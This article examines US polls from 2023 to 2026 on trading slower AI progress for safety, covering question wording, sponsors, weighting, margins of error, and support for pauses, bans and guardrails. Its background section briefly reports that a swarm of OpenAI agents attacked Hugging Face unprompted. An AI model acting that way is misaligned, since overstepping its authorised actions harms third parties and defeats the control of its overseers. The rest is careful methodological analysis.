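# Public opinion polls on trading slower AI progress for safety

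## What the polls ask and how to read them

Since 2023, pollsters have asked Americans whether they would accept slower progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in return for more safety. Slower progress gives researchers and governments more time to find out whether powerful AI systems are safe, but it also delays any benefits from those systems, in medicine for example. Pollsters differ a great deal in how much of this trade they describe. Some state the drawbacks of slowing down in the question. Others ask only whether AI is moving too fast, which respondents can say yes to without accepting any drawback.

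The polling began after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 proposed a pause in AI development. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. The laboratories did not pause, but by early April the polling company YouGov had asked American adults about the idea, and pollsters have continued to ask about versions of it since.

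The subject became much more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs, must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his own forecast a delay might postpone those cures.

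Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). So did President Trump. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quoted him the next day as saying that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". At the end of the month, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

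All this happened within weeks of the midterm elections, and the two sides were fighting partly over public opinion. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators thought the two companies were seeking both public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. A poll that appears to show the public on one side helps that side, so readers have good reason to look closely at what the pollster asked.

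### Rules, slowdown, pause and ban

Pollsters have asked Americans about four different proposals, which newspaper headlines tend to conflate. The mildest is a set of safety rules, such as requiring companies to test their models or let outsiders audit them. These rules slow development only because the work takes time. ABC News reported that Altman conceded that measures of this kind "have significant costs".

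In a slowdown, AI development continues, but more slowly than companies would choose, and the lower speed is itself the aim. Altman said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean halting model training.

A pause is a halt to some AI development, either for a fixed time, as in the 2023 letter, or until a condition such as proven safety is met. People who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to slow down or stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a research group, that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible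 and use the time to negotiate an international deal with China. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI should "slow down" could agree with either of them.

A ban is a prohibition on building certain AI systems. The word usually suggests something permanent, but some pollsters use it for a prohibition that ends once developers have shown the technology to be safe. In 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. In practice, such a ban is very close to a conditional pause, so two pollsters could describe much the same policy, one calling it a pause and the other a ban, and get different levels of support.

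It also matters which AI the question is about. The 2023 letter concerned only the training of the largest models, and its signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. A respondent who hears only "AI" may think of a chatbot, a nearby data centre or a self-driving truck.

### Three forms of question

A forced-choice question makes the respondent pick between two positions, each stated with its drawback or a competing aim. A pollster might set keeping safety rules, even if AI then develops more slowly, against developing AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Of the question forms in common use, this one comes closest to measuring a trade-off, because it states what would be given up. Its weakness is that the pollster decides what each position includes. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the signing of the White House accord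 that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", and a respondent who agrees with him has no option that fits that view.

In single-proposal questions, respondents say whether they support or oppose one policy, without being offered an alternative. This format suits a concrete plan, such as a six-month pause. But respondents are somewhat inclined to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, and they may not think of a downside unless the question mentions one. The same person can support a pause in one question and faster medical research in the next without having to reconcile the two.

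A pace question asks whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. The answer doesn't show why respondents hold that view or what remedy, if any, they would support. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver, for a story on one such poll, carried in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). His main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of job losses and have no opinion about whether companies can control it.

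All three forms also fail to measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Someone may favour a slowdown but never let it affect their vote.

### Who asks and who pays

Two of the pollsters, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the Pew Research Center, have no declared position on how fast AI should go. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institution at the University of Chicago, jointly run and fund the AP-NORC Center. Pew gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a philanthropic foundation, and does not take sides on policy.

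Gallup, a commercial polling company, has carried out its main AI surveys with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded SCSP in 2021 and has funded it through his philanthropy. SCSP aims to keep the United States competitive in AI and other technologies, above all against China, so it has more reason than a safety group to worry about falling behind. That interest is easier to see in the choice of subjects than in any slant in the wording. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which summarizes a web survey of 3,152 adults, is largely about how people use AI, how far they trust it and how to train workers for it.

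The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has the opposite interest and is open about it. In its 2023 launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, the think tank said it would "advocate for a cautious approach" and described its mission as channelling how Americans feel about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It wanted to shape public opinion as well as measure it. To its credit, AIPI also admitted there that AI was less salient than other political topics. The Future of Life Institute proposed a pause and later published polls about restrictions on AI, so it too has a stake in the answers.

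YouGov is a commercial firm that runs its own polls and also polls for clients, including AIPI and *The Economist*. Two "YouGov polls" on AI may therefore have the same kind of respondents but questions from quite different organizations.

A sponsored poll can still be accurate. Sponsors rarely need to tamper with the answers because they can choose the questions and decide which results to headline. Readers can guard against this by reading the toplines, the published document that gives each question's exact wording and overall results. The toplines also help because even honest summaries can contain mistakes. AIPI's 2023 announcement gave the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 percent in one place and 86 percent in another.

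### Panels, weights and the margin of error

Nearly all these polls draw on panels, which are standing groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys. Pollsters recruit the members of a probability panel by random selection from the population. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), which documents a July survey, NORC draws households at random from a list that covers about 97 percent of the country's households. It then contacts them by post, email, telephone and in person, and people cannot volunteer. Gallup and Pew also maintain probability panels.

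Members of an opt-in panel signed up themselves, often through a website. This is much cheaper, and it is how YouGov finds its respondents. But people who join survey sites may differ from everyone else in ways that affect their answers, which seems plausible for a poll about technology.

Random selection does not remove that worry entirely, because people can refuse. In the July survey, about 25 percent of the households that NORC approached had joined the panel, and about 30 percent of the members it then invited completed the questionnaire, for an overall response rate of 7.4 percent.

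Both kinds of pollster therefore weight their results. If young men make up 10 percent of adults but only 5 percent of respondents, each young man's answers count double. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. For an opt-in survey of registered voters, Harris Poll (2025) listed many more characteristics, including income, party, ideology and how likely a person is to be online. Weighting can make a sample match the population on the listed characteristics, but it does little to correct for differences in others, such as enthusiasm for gadgets, unless they happen to go along with age or education. Opt-in pollsters depend more on weighting because they don't start with a random sample.

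The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that allows for chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and everyone answers, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of people giving a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. Pollsters normally set p at one half, where the margin is widest.

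*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults interviewed on 24–28 September 2026. AP-NORC published a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, higher than the 2.1 points given by the standard formula for a simple random sample.

The difference comes from the weighting and the design of the panel. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, half the people count as 1.5 people each and the other half as 0.5. The total is still 1,000, but the result depends more heavily on 500 of them and is only as precise as a simple random sample of 800. Statisticians call this increase in variance the design effect. In the September survey it is (2.9 / 2.1)², or about 1.9, so the 2,140 interviews gave about as much information as 1,140 from a simple random sample.

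Harris Poll's margin of error appears to leave out the effect of weighting. It gave 1.99 points for 2,413 voters, almost exactly what the simple formula yields. That is much smaller than AP-NORC's margin, but Harris's 273 extra respondents account for only about a tenth of a point of the difference. The Economist/YouGov (2026), also an opt-in poll, appears to include the effect of weighting, since it gave 3.1 points for 1,682 adult citizens and the simple formula gives 2.4. Margins for subgroups are wider in any poll. In AP-NORC's July survey, the margin was 3.7 points overall, 5.4 for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans.

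Neither margin of error, 2.1 or 2.9 points, allows for error from the wording of the question. The formula uses only the share of people giving an answer and the number interviewed, and the design effect adjusts for weighting. In the September survey, 64 percent answered "too fast" and 27 percent chose the middle option, "about right". If AP-NORC had not offered a middle option, those 27 percent would have had to choose a side or decline to answer. If a quarter of them had chosen "too fast", the headline figure would have risen by nearly seven points, more than twice the published margin. Interviewing ten times as many people would cut that margin to under one point but would not reduce the seven-point shift.

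## Polls that set safety rules against speed

In April and May 2025, Gallup and SCSP asked American adults to choose between two positions on what the government should do about AI. One was to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly. The other was to develop AI "as quickly as possible", even if that meant reducing those rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure. Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents.

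When one side leads by 71 points, sampling error hardly matters. It is less clear what the 80 percent thought they were agreeing to.

### What the 80 percent agreed to

Gallup put safety and data security into a single option. A respondent who worries only that a chatbot company will leak her bank details has good reason to choose the rules, and so does one who fears that AI will escape human control. The result doesn't separate these two concerns, and data security is probably the more familiar one.

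The word "maintain" implies that the rules already exist, so choosing speed means giving up a safeguard, which people tend to resist more than doing without a new one. There was little to maintain, since Time noted in a story about a June 2024 poll that the country had no comprehensive AI regulation. People who want strict new laws and people who are happy with things as they are would also have to pick the same answer.

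Gallup also did not name any rule, as Vigers and Lall acknowledge. Elsewhere in the survey, 97 percent of respondents agreed that AI safety and security need rules of some kind, but they disagreed about who should write them. The government was the choice of 54 percent, while 53 percent wanted companies to draw up a shared set (respondents could apparently pick both). Only 16 percent would let each company write its own. Because nearly everyone favoured rules, an option that reduced them was unlikely to do well.

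Gallup's question also leaves out the length of the delay. "More slowly" could mean an extra week of testing before each release, or it could mean ten years. And because the delay comes after "even if", a respondent who believes that good rules cause no delay can choose them without giving anything up. A pollster who wanted to know how much delay people would accept could randomly assign respondents different delays, such as six months, two years and ten years, and see where support began to fall. The answers to Gallup's question show that most Americans would not drop safety rules just to go faster, but not that they want a slowdown for its own sake.

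Gallup and SCSP surveyed adults again in June 2026, but Gallup's summary gives no new figure for the choice between rules and speed. It reports that people had become less optimistic about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs, while trust in AI was low and largely unchanged. In 2025, only 30 percent of those who favoured the rules trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56 percent of those who favoured speed. If trust has barely changed, a large swing towards speed seems unlikely, but Gallup measured the 80 percent support for the rules well before AI industry leaders began calling for a slowdown.

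A second forced choice from the same year gave a closer result. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77 percent of Americans would rather companies take their time over AI and "get it right the first time", even if that delays breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted companies to move quickly and accept mistakes along the way. The two shares add up to 100, so Harris, which ran the poll, apparently offered no "unsure" option.

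Among Gallup respondents who took a side, 90 percent chose the rules, compared with 77 percent who chose slowness in the Axios Harris poll, which had no "unsure" option. That missing option could explain most of the gap only if nearly all undecided people lean towards speed, which seems unlikely. The wording may be a better explanation. Harris told respondents they stood to lose "breakthroughs", which sound worth having, whereas Gallup mentioned only that "capabilities" would develop more slowly.

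But the questions differ in other ways. Harris asked about companies and Gallup about the government, and neither Harris option mentioned safety. The phrase "get it right the first time" also implies that going slowly works, which nobody can promise. Support for going slowly fell from 91 percent among baby boomers to 77 percent in Generation X and 63 percent among millennials but, a little surprisingly, rose to 74 percent in Generation Z, the youngest group.

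### China as the cost of slowing down

Politicians who oppose strict AI rules usually argue that such rules would make the United States fall behind China. Gallup's question about rules and speed did not mention China or any other rival, but in the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 percent of adults must have both chosen rules over speed and said a US lead was important, since 80 percent chose rules and only 21 percent did not call a lead important.

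These answers are compatible. A respondent may think that leading in AI is important but not the top priority, that the country can slow down somewhat and stay ahead, or that its rivals will slow down too. People who call leading important also differ in how strongly they feel about it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent of adults thought it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI. Another 34 percent thought it somewhat important, and 22 percent thought it not too important or not important at all. The first two groups total 77 percent, close to Gallup's figure, but nearly half of them thought it only somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 percent against 34 percent), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to do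 so than those under 30 (56 percent against 26 percent).

Another part of the Gallup survey suggests that mentioning a rival can change people's answers considerably. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, reported that 39 percent supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries had built such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Weapons are a special case, since their purpose is to match an enemy. Still, support for the safety rules would probably have fallen from 80 percent if the question had mentioned China.

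Polls that mentioned China had mixed results. The Center for Data Innovation's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) reported that 43 percent preferred to stay at the technological frontier, while 35 percent preferred to develop AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead. This is the only result in this section that favors speed. In the Center's summary, however, only the responsible option has a drawback, whereas Gallup's respondents had to accept less safety to choose speed. A June 2024 AIPI poll found the opposite preference, with 50 percent favoring safety restrictions and testing and 23 percent favoring outpacing China.

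The most recent of these polls is by Change Research, a polling company, which surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might then lose its lead to China. More Republicans took that side than opposed it. A year earlier, the company had found a majority for stricter rules even if they made American firms less competitive, but a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. Gallup found much the same pattern, but Change Research's 2026 poll made voters choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead. Swartz's article gives no percentages for that choice, so the size of the majority is unclear.

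Describing the downside of safety rules as a lost lead is also a problem because few Americans think the United States has one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent called the two about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead sees no lead to lose, but might still object to falling further behind. The polls that mention China therefore offer some evidence that support for safety rules persists despite the competition, but they give no reliable estimate of how much it shrinks.

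### "Too fast" and what it leaves out

Most headlines about AI polls in 2026 came from questions about the pace of AI progress, which attach no downside to any answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported the result of a February survey. The survey sampled 5,119 adults, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Fox News had asked voters a similar question in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

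YouGov ran two polls on this trade-off for *The Economist* in the spring. It described the first in *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) and the second, three weeks later, in *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). AP-NORC's survey followed in September. The table's last column excludes respondents who were unsure or gave no answer.

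| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those who chose a pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (RealClearPolling) | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | none | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

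The polls show no sign that concern fell after early May. The share answering "too fast" peaked then and was six points lower three weeks later, but according to the toplines from The Economist/YouGov, respondents in early May could choose only "too fast", "the right pace" or "too slowly". In the later poll, 12 percent gave none of those answers. Among people who did choose a pace, "too fast" was slightly more common in the later poll, though the difference is within the 3.5-point margin of error that YouGov gave for the first one. There is also no sign that the alarming news of the summer and the September calls for a slowdown raised the figure, since AP-NORC's result is one of the lower ones, though differences in wording and panels could hide a modest change.

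The gap between the parties seems to have grown. In early May, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said "too fast", and three weeks later the figures were 71 and 66. In AP-NORC's poll, they were 76 and 54. Its interviews began after President Trump had publicly opposed slowing down, and some Republicans may have followed him. The poll's wording may also have had an effect, because it asked about AI development "in the U.S.", which could have made people think of foreign competition.

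Respondents who say AI is moving too fast are not agreeing to any particular policy or trade-off. In the Fox News poll, 59 percent said AI was moving too quickly, but only 36 percent were confident that the federal government could regulate it properly. Some of the people who dislike the pace may therefore object even more to the federal government setting it.

People also have different reasons for saying that AI is advancing too quickly. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 65 percent said it was, but only 22 percent agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence. At least 43 percent of adults therefore thought AI was moving too quickly without agreeing with that prediction. In the same poll, 65 percent agreed that AI would open up ways of doing things that we cannot imagine today, so at least 30 percent must have believed this and also thought AI was moving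 too quickly. Slowing down would be a real sacrifice for them, but YouGov did not ask them to choose between slower progress and these new possibilities.

Fear for jobs doesn't fully explain the answers either. In early May, 60 percent of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on, a higher share than among older people. Yet 64 percent of them said AI was advancing too fast, the lowest share of any age group, compared with 79 percent of people aged 65 and over.

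### How much AI matters to voters

In September, AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI and also how important various aims should be in the government's approach to it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy that highly. About half did so for innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so the results show which aims have the widest strong support, but not which ones people would sacrifice for the others.

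It also doesn't show how AI compares with inflation or immigration as an issue. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) gathered the main figures on this in *Was this the AI election?*, written for Transformer, an AI policy publication, just before the 3 November midterms. When *The New York Times* and Siena asked voters to name the issue that mattered most to their vote, less than half a percent named AI or data centres, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem.

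Exit polls then seemed to show the reverse. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The results differ mainly because the polls asked different questions. A voter can name only one most important issue but any number of major factors, and voters asked directly about data centres may give them more weight than they did in the voting booth.

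Commentators disagreed about what this meant. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argued that AI had mattered much more, citing the exit polls and 41 local ballot initiatives on data centres, of which opponents won all but two (Gage counts all but one). But Reason also reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It thought this might be because Republicans had turned against the centres too, and it conceded that no single issue could explain such a lopsided result. The evidence seems to fit Hashim's judgment better for the national vote and Reason's better for the local ballots.

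An issue can lead to new laws even if few voters consider it a priority. Hashim expects the new Democratic majorities to pass a bill within months that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, although the president would have to sign it. The ballot measures could slow AI sooner. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria on data centres might affect about 45 percent of the computing capacity planned in the United States. But according to Reason, voters object to data centres mainly because they could raise electricity prices, so many who voted to block them may have had no view about AI safety.

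## Polls on a pause or a ban, and how wording changes the answer

Twelve days after the date of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question began by stating that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine percent supported a pause, 13 percent opposed it and 18 percent were unsure. By the simple formula, the margin of error for a sample that large is only 0.7 points, but that doesn't account for the wording of the question, which told respondents who wanted a pause and why without giving any opposing view.

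YouGov also tried three other wordings at about that time and found support of 58 to 61 percent. One of them included a short statement of the opposing view, and 60 percent still supported a pause, with 21 percent against. Rethink Priorities, a research group, then put a similar question to 2,444 adults in April 2023. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and briefly explained why others disagreed. Of those surveyed, 51 percent supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know.

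Hearing the other side may not fully explain the fall from 69 to 51 percent, because when YouGov added an opposing view, support stayed within the range of its other two wordings. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain why its figure was lower than YouGov's. Some of the difference probably comes from the neutral option, which people with weak opinions could choose. Among respondents who took a side, 84 percent supported a pause in YouGov's large poll, 74 percent in its version with an opposing view, and 67 percent in the Rethink Priorities survey.

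The samples differed too. Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, then used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each demographic group and added the groups up in proportion to the population. The same survey asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and found 70 percent in favour and 21 percent opposed. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question three months earlier, in January 2023, and found 55 percent in favour and 41 percent opposed. If method and a few months of news can move an answer by 15 points with nearly the same wording, it is unclear how much of the gap on the pause is due to wording. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one when the question gave both sides. To measure the effect of the opposing argument, one pollster would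 have to show it to a random half of a single sample.

Rethink Priorities also found that support for a pause did not vary with party, although Democrats were more supportive than others of a federal regulator. It suggested that some respondents may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, since the question did not require government action. It warned that surveys on a subject so new to most people may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that respondents make up on the spot.

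### Four wordings from one sponsor

AIPI asked about slowing and pausing AI in several ways during 2023, and YouGov conducted the interviews. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists four of the results. The last column of the table excludes people who took neither side.

| AIPI question (2023) | For slowing or pausing | Against | Neither or unsure | For, among those who took a side |
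|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go "slowly and deliberately", or speed up development | 82% | 8% | 10% | 91% |
| Slow down development and deployment, or do both more quickly | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| It would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% | 12% | 70% |
| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 26% | 66% |

The same sponsor could therefore have reported support of 82 percent or 49 percent in the same year. The first question has the easiest option to choose, because hardly anyone would object to working "deliberately". The first two questions also make faster development the only alternative, with no middle option for people content with the pace of AI. Public First, a polling company, offered a middle option that year. In its results, also recorded by AI Impacts, 33 percent wanted to slow AI development, 11 percent wanted to accelerate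 it and 39 percent wanted it to continue at about the same pace. Many of the 72 percent who told AIPI they wanted a slowdown might have picked that middle option.

The third question covers both stopping AI and slowing it down, so the 62 percent who agreed include people who wanted either one. The fourth is the only one to mention legal force, and it has the lowest support. Compared with the third question, support was 13 points lower, the share taking neither side was 14 points higher, and opposition was no higher. This suggests that the idea of a legal pause made people hesitate more than it turned them against slowing down. AI Impacts took these results from more than one survey, so differences between the samples may account for a few of those points.

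AIPI announced in August 2023 that 72 percent of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. Neither of AI Impacts' first two results matches that pair of figures. AIPI may have combined the 72 percent from one question with the 8 percent from the other, or AI Impacts may have copied a figure wrongly. Voters preferred slowing down by a wide margin either way, but the mismatch is a reason to quote each figure with its question.

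### Pauses with a condition attached

Some newer polls have asked about a pause that would last until a condition is met, rather than for six months. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults from July and August 2025, which the polling company funded itself. Respondents read that some experts wanted to temporarily halt work on AI that can do most tasks better than people, "until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven percent favoured the idea, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were unsure.

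The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults followed in the autumn. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. Support in these two polls was close to the 69 percent YouGov found in 2023, although the pauses are very different. YouGov's six-month pause is short and has a fixed end. A pause until regulations are in place depends on Congress, and one that lasts until safety is proven might never end. Three polls by three companies are too few to be sure, but the similar results suggest that many people respond to the general idea of a pause and pay little attention to its terms.

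Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches separately, so respondents could support as many as they liked. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third of adults must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Those two approaches have similar aims, but answers were less consistent among people who scored lowest on a test of what AI can already do. The immediate pause was their second most popular approach, yet 39 percent of them supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares in any group. Some of them may have been agreeing with whatever they read.

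The survey is more useful for separating support for a permanent ban from support for a conditional one. Bryson Gillette described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Thirty percent thought such systems should never be developed. About a third would allow them only after developers had confirmed that they could control them and make them safe. A headline could report that a majority opposes superhuman AI by combining the two groups, but neither group is a majority alone.

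It is hard to tell whether support for a pause has changed since 2023, because nobody seems to have kept asking the same question. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens about AI in the spring, but none of the 30 questions it published was about a pause. It found that 48 percent wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27 percent somewhat more. Concern that AI would end the human race had barely changed, with 18 percent very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, compared with 18 and 28 percent in YouGov's spring 2023 poll. That gives little reason to think support for a pause had changed much by April 2026.

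In September 2026, the month Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The preference for slowing can be consistent with the majorities for a pause a year earlier, even though a pause is a kind of stop, because someone who accepts a pause when it is the only proposal may still prefer a milder policy when one is offered.

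### Guardrails, a ban or no regulation

AIPI tested almost exactly that in June 2026, when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of three forced-choice questions built from the same three policies:

- Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the companies that make AI models would face no additional rules.
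- Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control.
- Under the "ban", building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved that they would be safe.

The ban is therefore what other pollsters would call a pause until safety is proven.

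Voters chose guardrails over no regulation by 78 percent to 8, guardrails over the ban by 66 percent to 21, and the ban over no regulation by 63 percent to 17. Majorities therefore ranked guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. Pairwise votes do not always produce a ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every individual voter is consistent.

The figures also suggest that many of the ban's supporters did not want it for its own sake. Sixty-three percent of voters chose it over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it over guardrails. So at least 42 percent of voters (63 minus 21), or two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the first pairing, did not choose it once guardrails were available. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, draws the same conclusion and interprets the 63 percent more as a refusal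 to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. The pattern holds in both parties. Among Democrats, 73 percent chose the ban over no regulation and 26 percent chose it over guardrails. Among Republicans, the figures were 56 and 18 percent.

AIPI also asked the same voters whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Eighty-two percent agreed and 8 percent disagreed. The statement is close to the idea behind the ban, which 63 percent or 21 percent supported, depending on the alternative offered. At least 48 percent of voters must have agreed with the statement and also preferred guardrails to the ban. Those answers can be consistent, because the statement covers only AI smarter than humans and would not make anything illegal, whereas the ban covers anything more powerful than today's systems. Guardrails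 that stop AI from escaping human control might also seem to meet the statement's condition. An advocate of a pause who quoted the 82 percent as support for a legal halt would be claiming much more than these voters agreed to.

The wording favoured the guardrails option, which named two frightening dangers it would prevent but no cost, delay or lost benefit. The toplines for the three questions above do not match the AI Policy Institute's description, in its report, of its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". AIPI did include objections in other questions. When it told voters that opponents thought mandatory safety tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71 percent still supported the tests and 13 percent opposed them. With similar objections, 65 percent supported a formal safety review and 19 percent opposed it. Support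 was lowest for government testing focused on national security, with 59 percent in favour and 23 percent against after voters were told it could slow American AI development. Because these are different policies, the lower figures do not measure the effect of the objections, but the results do show that most voters supported safety checks just after reading about a drawback.

A parallel set of questions about local data centres produced the same ranking. By 57 percent to 21, voters preferred no new data centres in their community to data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails on their AI systems, support for keeping them out fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent preferred to allow them. That 19-point drop is less than half the drop in support for a ban on more powerful AI. Voters seem to object more firmly to a nearby data centre than to a more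 capable model, perhaps because AI rules don't address noise or electricity bills.

### Whether sponsors get the answers they want

AIPI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for tighter control of AI, so a sceptic can object that they choose wordings that produce support for it. The range of AIPI's 2023 results shows how much a sponsor can change the answer by changing the wording. The June 2026 questions may also have favoured AIPI's position, because they presented guardrails, which it campaigns for, as the moderate course between two extremes. People often favour a middle option, and some voters might have chosen a fourth policy over guardrails, such as voluntary testing by companies, if it had been offered. In a separate question, though, voters preferred required review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22.

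Advocates can also overstate results when they summarize other people's polls. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen claimed in an April 2026 memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". In an AIPI poll two months later, only 21 percent of respondents chose even a temporary ban on more powerful systems when guardrails were the alternative.

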